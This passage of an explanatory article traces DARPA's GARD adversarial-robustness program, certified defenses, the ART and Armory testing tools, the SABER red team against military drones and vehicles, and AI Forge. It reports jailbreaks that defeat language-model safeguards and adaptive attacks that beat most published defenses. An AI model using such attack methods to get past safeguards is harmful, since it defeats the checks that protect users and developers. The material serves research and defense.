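Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the copies, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64.

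The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its color values, which are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch of 75 by 75 pixels that shifts every value by half the scale has a size of about 65, a hundred times the guaranteed limit, so the guarantee in this example would not cover a sticker of that size.

Cullen and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The calculation shows that small changes will not alter the label, but not that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the system can certify the wrong answer. In their example, a useless classifier that chooses the same label for every input with 75% confidence would receive a certificate every time. They warn that users may see such certificates as "more security theater than actual security."

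Draper also pursued the underlying theory through Geometries of Learning, another of his DARPA programs. DARPA invited proposals in January 2022 and limited each award to $1 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts Geometries of Learning (GoL) funding opp*. The program treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the image's values. Most points in that space look like random noise. DARPA hypothesized that natural images lie on manifolds, smooth surfaces that fill only a tiny part of the space.

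A neural network still assigns a label to every point, including the noise. DARPA suggested that this might be why attacks work, since a small change could move an image off the surface to a place where the network's labels mean little. If researchers could describe the surface, they might be able to restrict the network to it. DARPA also hoped to learn whether a training set was large enough and when a few added or missing pictures would change a network's decisions.

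One award went to a team under Teledyne that included mathematicians at George Mason University and worked from April 2022 to August 2023, according to the Center for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence's *Antil & Berry studying Geometries Of Learning (GoL)*. At Colorado State, Draper's university, the mathematician Michael Kirby led DARPA-funded work on how the geometry of learning could explain attacks, according to SoS-VO's *CSU Researchers Funded by DARPA to Demystify Neural Networks, Improve Cybersecurity*.

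Gong, Turaga and colleagues (2025), in *Geometries of learning*, introduced a journal collection of twelve papers on the subject and thanked Draper for his "vision and leadership." One of the papers complicates DARPA's hypothesis because its attacks fooled trained classifiers by moving images along an approximation of the surface instead of away from it. Keeping a network to natural images might therefore stop some attacks but not all. Gong and colleagues still called the theory of neural networks "under-explored" and listed larger networks, including the kind behind modern language models, as future work.

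Later theoretical work has dealt more with why attacks are easy than with how to measure protection. The University of Iowa (2026) reported mathematical evidence that neural networks have a fundamental weakness with high-dimensional data, such as images with many pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found in tests on many datasets and networks that attacks became easier as the number of dimensions grew. It left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

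### Whether defenses have improved

Draper was partly right that the practice was improving. In 2022 Carlini said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses when they tried hard, and that progress on certified defenses for ImageNet had surprised him. He still thought it might be possible to protect systems against practical attacks, as opposed to the worst possible ones. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he was gloomier, saying that more than nine thousand papers in ten years had brought "very limited progress" in defending against small changes to images, and that the best results had leveled off after 2020.

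Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* (2025) announced a new defense meant to remove the attack from an input before the model uses it. Many earlier defenses failed when other researchers tested them, so independent tests matter more than such an announcement.

Language models have made the problem harder and have also blurred a distinction Draper made about GARD's scope. When the Open Source Initiative asked about dangerous uses of AI, he said that GARD dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it should, and that harmful use of a system that works as intended was a question for regulators and policy experts. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has tried to block, fits both categories, because the attacker defeats a safeguard, as in an adversarial attack, to misuse abilities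 that work properly.

Rando and colleagues argue that such attacks are harder to study than altered images. A researcher can easily check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker may write anything instead of making a small change. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

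*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most defenses for language models had not been tested against strong attacks adapted to them, and judged that they were evaluated less well than the field's defenses had been a decade earlier. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whose inventors had reported rates near zero. GARD's self-study exercises were meant to prevent this kind of inadequate testing.

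Some researchers have since adopted stricter tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defenses against jailbreaks, reports only results from attackers who know the defense they face. It also identifies the one defense that was not tested with an adapted attack for lack of resources.

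## What became of the program, its tools and Draper, 2023 to 2026

While at DARPA, Draper expected GARD's funding to end in 2024. He planned for IBM to maintain ART and for Two Six Technologies to maintain Armory, the testbed it had built, until an international community of developers took over. The funding ended on schedule, and ART still had many users in 2026. Armory went to another Pentagon office, which paid Two Six to rebuild it, but the new version attracted few public users.

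### The end of GARD

Draper left DARPA in 2023, before GARD's last phase ended. His successor was probably Alvaro Velasquez. In April 2024 ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, cited Velasquez on the program's aims, but it described him only as "a program manager at the agency" and gave no date for a handover. The same article dated GARD's announcement to January 2022, almost three years too late. DARPA's page on GARD doesn't name a manager.

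On March 27, 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon formed CDAO in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Turek called CDAO a natural partner because DARPA works early in the research process and CDAO can distribute the results widely. He also said CDAO could adapt the tools to military needs, which had been outside GARD's scope.

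Turek also said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise. DefenseScoop reported no scores to support this. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025.

### JATIC, the Pentagon's testing software

CDAO's software for testing AI comes from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described the goal as an interoperable set of tools for rigorously testing AI models. Kitware, which builds some of the tools, wrote in *CDAO JATIC* that military programs had each been developing their own test software, with little assurance that it was mature or would work with other programs' software.

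CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the month before Turek spoke, lists ART and Armory among the available tools. Other tools on the list compare datasets, show which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, or imitate the changes a real sensor would introduce. CDAO treated adversarial attacks, GARD's whole subject, as one of several things to check before using a model.

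JATIC also has its own edition of ART, called HEART. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a selection of ART's methods that follows the same conventions as the other JATIC tools. HEART comes with guides and a graphical interface for people who write little code, so a military tester can run some of ART's attacks without learning the full library, which was written largely for researchers and developers.

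### The old and new Armory

Two Six started on JATIC's version of Armory in 2023, while GARD was still running. The company copied the original code, expecting the new version to "diverge radically," and at first kept the copy on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software. Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, a document for JATIC's leaders, proposed making the new version public and having it replace the old one by the end of 2023. The new version became armory-library, whose documentation acknowledges money from both DARPA and a US Army contract for JATIC.

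The original Armory was a laboratory system that gave all of GARD's teams the same test conditions. An engineer checking a model for a particular job usually wants something different, a set of functions to call from existing code. Two Six rebuilt Armory for that purpose:

| | GARD's Armory | armory-library |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | GARD's research teams | Machine learning engineers in general |
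| How a test runs | From a configuration file, in a container | From Python code that the user writes |
| Data and models | Supplied with fixed scenarios | Chosen by the user, often from public collections |
| Attacks | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion only at first |
| Examples | Included | In a separate package |

The new library still takes the same basic measurements as the old one, and it can also produce charts that help an engineer see where the model fails. But users now choose their own data and attacks, so two teams can compare results only if they agree on a test beforehand. GARD's fixed scenarios had provided a common test. The new library also could not test for poisoning, so an engineer worried about a backdoor in a road sign classifier would have needed another tool. In 2025, the *armory-library* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed poisoning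 tests as planned for a future release.

Two Six Technologies said it would archive GARD's Armory in 2024 and stop developing it. The Ecosyste.ms index entry for the old version, *armory-testbed*, carries a notice that only GARD teams should use that version and everyone else should switch to armory-library.

Outsiders could propose changes to the new library, but only Two Six employees could accept them. JATIC's private server was to copy the public code automatically, so accepted outside contributions could reach the Pentagon's version too. Draper had hoped for an international community, but the 73 code changes that Ecosyste.ms recorded in the year to July 2025 all came from three people, at least two of whom worked for Two Six.

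### Releases and users

Two Six had promised JATIC's other contractors a new version of armory-library every quarter. It published twelve between August 2023 and June 2024, according to piwheels' *armory-library*, but no more through at least the spring of 2026. Programmers were still changing the code in July 2025, more than a year after the last release.

The table compares armory-library with ART. The armory-library figures come from Ecosyste.ms and, for 2026, DepScope's *armory-library*. The ART figures come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counts downloads, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which tracks research code. A star is a bookmark that a user adds on GitHub, where both projects keep their code.

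| | armory-library | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release | June 26, 2024 (as of about May 2026) | July 7, 2025 (as of June 2026) |
| Last recorded code change | July 14, 2025 (as of July 2025) | December 12, 2025 (as of June 2026) |
| Downloads | 61 a month (August 2025), 3 a week (about May 2026) | 27,716 in 30 days (June 2026) |
| Stars | 18 (July 2025) | 6,028 (June 2026) |

Even the retired Armory had more users than its replacement by these measures, with 183 stars and, in about August 2025, 227 downloads a month.

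ART was older and more independent. IBM released it in 2018 and moved it in 2020 to the LF AI & Data Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2021, the month DARPA publicized GARD's tools, LF AI & Data promoted ART to "graduate" status, which requires wide adoption, contributions from several organizations and open governance. DARPA and Two Six were among the contributors and adopters named at the time. ART then had about 2,800 stars, less than half its 2026 total.

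The Linux Foundation's undated status page for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox shows contributors from 126 organizations but only three active maintainers who can accept changes. It rates the project's health as "Fair," at 43 out of 65 points, with slow development as the main weakness.

Slow development matters for security. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), which the US standards agency published in May, describes a flaw in one component of ART that could let a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the tester's computer. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, which was still the latest release in June. This is an awkward weakness in a security tool because testers often have to load models they have no reason to trust.

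Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. The pepy.tech figures include downloads by automated systems, which may download ART again every time a programmer changes some other piece of software. Armory-library depends on ART, so installing it usually downloads ART too. But a company can download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines. JATIC's contractors could also get armory-library from their own server, and the public figures wouldn't include those downloads.

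ART's numbers are large enough to show continuing interest, but they don't show whether its users are students repeating published attacks or companies protecting products. Armory-library gets three downloads a week, so it is unlikely to have a large public following, but that figure is almost no evidence about its use inside the Pentagon.

### SABER and attacks on fielded systems

In March 2025, DARPA announced a program to find out how vulnerable military AI is in the field. The program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), would run for 24 months under Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). It would create a red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to expose its weaknesses. DARPA planned to start work in early November 2025.

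Researchers had shown many attacks in laboratories, but usually with far more control over the conditions than an enemy would have. The security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown," according to DARPA's *SABER*. GARD could not have determined these risks because it excluded military systems.

SABER differs from GARD in other ways. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that the program "is not interested in defense," although the red team would share what it learned with the people who run the systems. SABER's teams were to develop new attacks, whereas GARD's could use only published ones. They also need DARPA's approval to publish, while GARD's teams published freely. Anyone who attends SABER's exercises needs a secret-level clearance.

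*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned sets of exercises. In the first, the red team would try to slow or stop a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it would try to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team could combine adversarial patches with hacking, electronic warfare and physical tricks, as long as the target was the AI. For example, it might hack a camera to corrupt its images, but disabling the vehicle through ordinary hacking that didn't involve its AI would not count.

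DARPA scored GARD's teams on how much accuracy a defense restored. SABER's score, R, instead measures the attackers:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows a vehicle from 10 mph to 5, then P is 0.5 and R is 2.

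Bastian's goal for the last experiment in each exercise was an R 40% above the starting level, or 2.8 in this example. If time and cost stayed the same, the attackers would have to slow the vehicle to about 0.7 mph. A weaker attack could also reach the goal if it was quicker and cheaper to produce. Bastian proposed 1/R as a rough measure of the system's security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become stronger or cheaper, even though the risk should rise.

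None of these SABER documents mentions GARD. ART appears once, in an image credit on a slide with the statement that "no adequate techniques and tools exist" for military red teams to test AI under operational conditions. This suggests that Bastian did not regard GARD's tools as sufficient for such tests, but the complaint is limited in scope. ART and Armory were built to test models, while SABER concerns whole vehicles with sensors, data links and other software that an attacker could use to reach the model.

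### AI Forge and the return to defense

DARPA returned to defending machine learning in AI Forge, a program it runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing. The program is meant to give university researchers access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants from June 2026, lists three research areas: understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping models under human control, and adversarial robustness. The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies.

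The section on robustness covers threats that GARD barely addressed. An attacker may now be another AI system that sends thousands of probes a second and adapts to the replies. DARPA wants defenses that detect such probing and make it require more resources. It also wants groups of AI agents to keep working together safely after an attacker has taken over some of them.

Poisoning, which GARD studied, has become harder to prevent because developers train large models on much of the internet. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that so much data is clean, and asks for ways to limit how much a few bad files can affect the finished model. Systems that keep learning while in use, the subject of Siegelmann's earlier DARPA program, face this problem continuously, since any new input could be an attempt at poisoning.

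The last robustness challenge is measurement. DARPA asks for common metrics, realistic attack scenarios and repeatable tests that an official could rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. GARD had set out in 2019 to build similar scenario tests, and Draper had hoped Armory would help regulators and buyers. The AI Forge guide does not mention GARD, so any influence from GARD is a guess, but DARPA evidently considered measurement unsolved.

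### Draper back at Colorado State

Draper returned to Colorado State University in 2023 as chair of the computer science department. DARPA gave him its Meritorious Service Medal the same year. Draper lists himself as vice chair in 2023–2024 and chair in 2024–2025 of the Information Science and Technology group (ISAT), which advises the DARPA office where he had worked. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, runs the group for DARPA.

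In a profile for journalists, Colorado State University says Draper's most recent project covers visual agents, augmented reality and defending AI systems against adversarial attacks. The profile is undated, and those subjects closely match the programs he managed at DARPA, so it may refer to that work rather than new research at the university.
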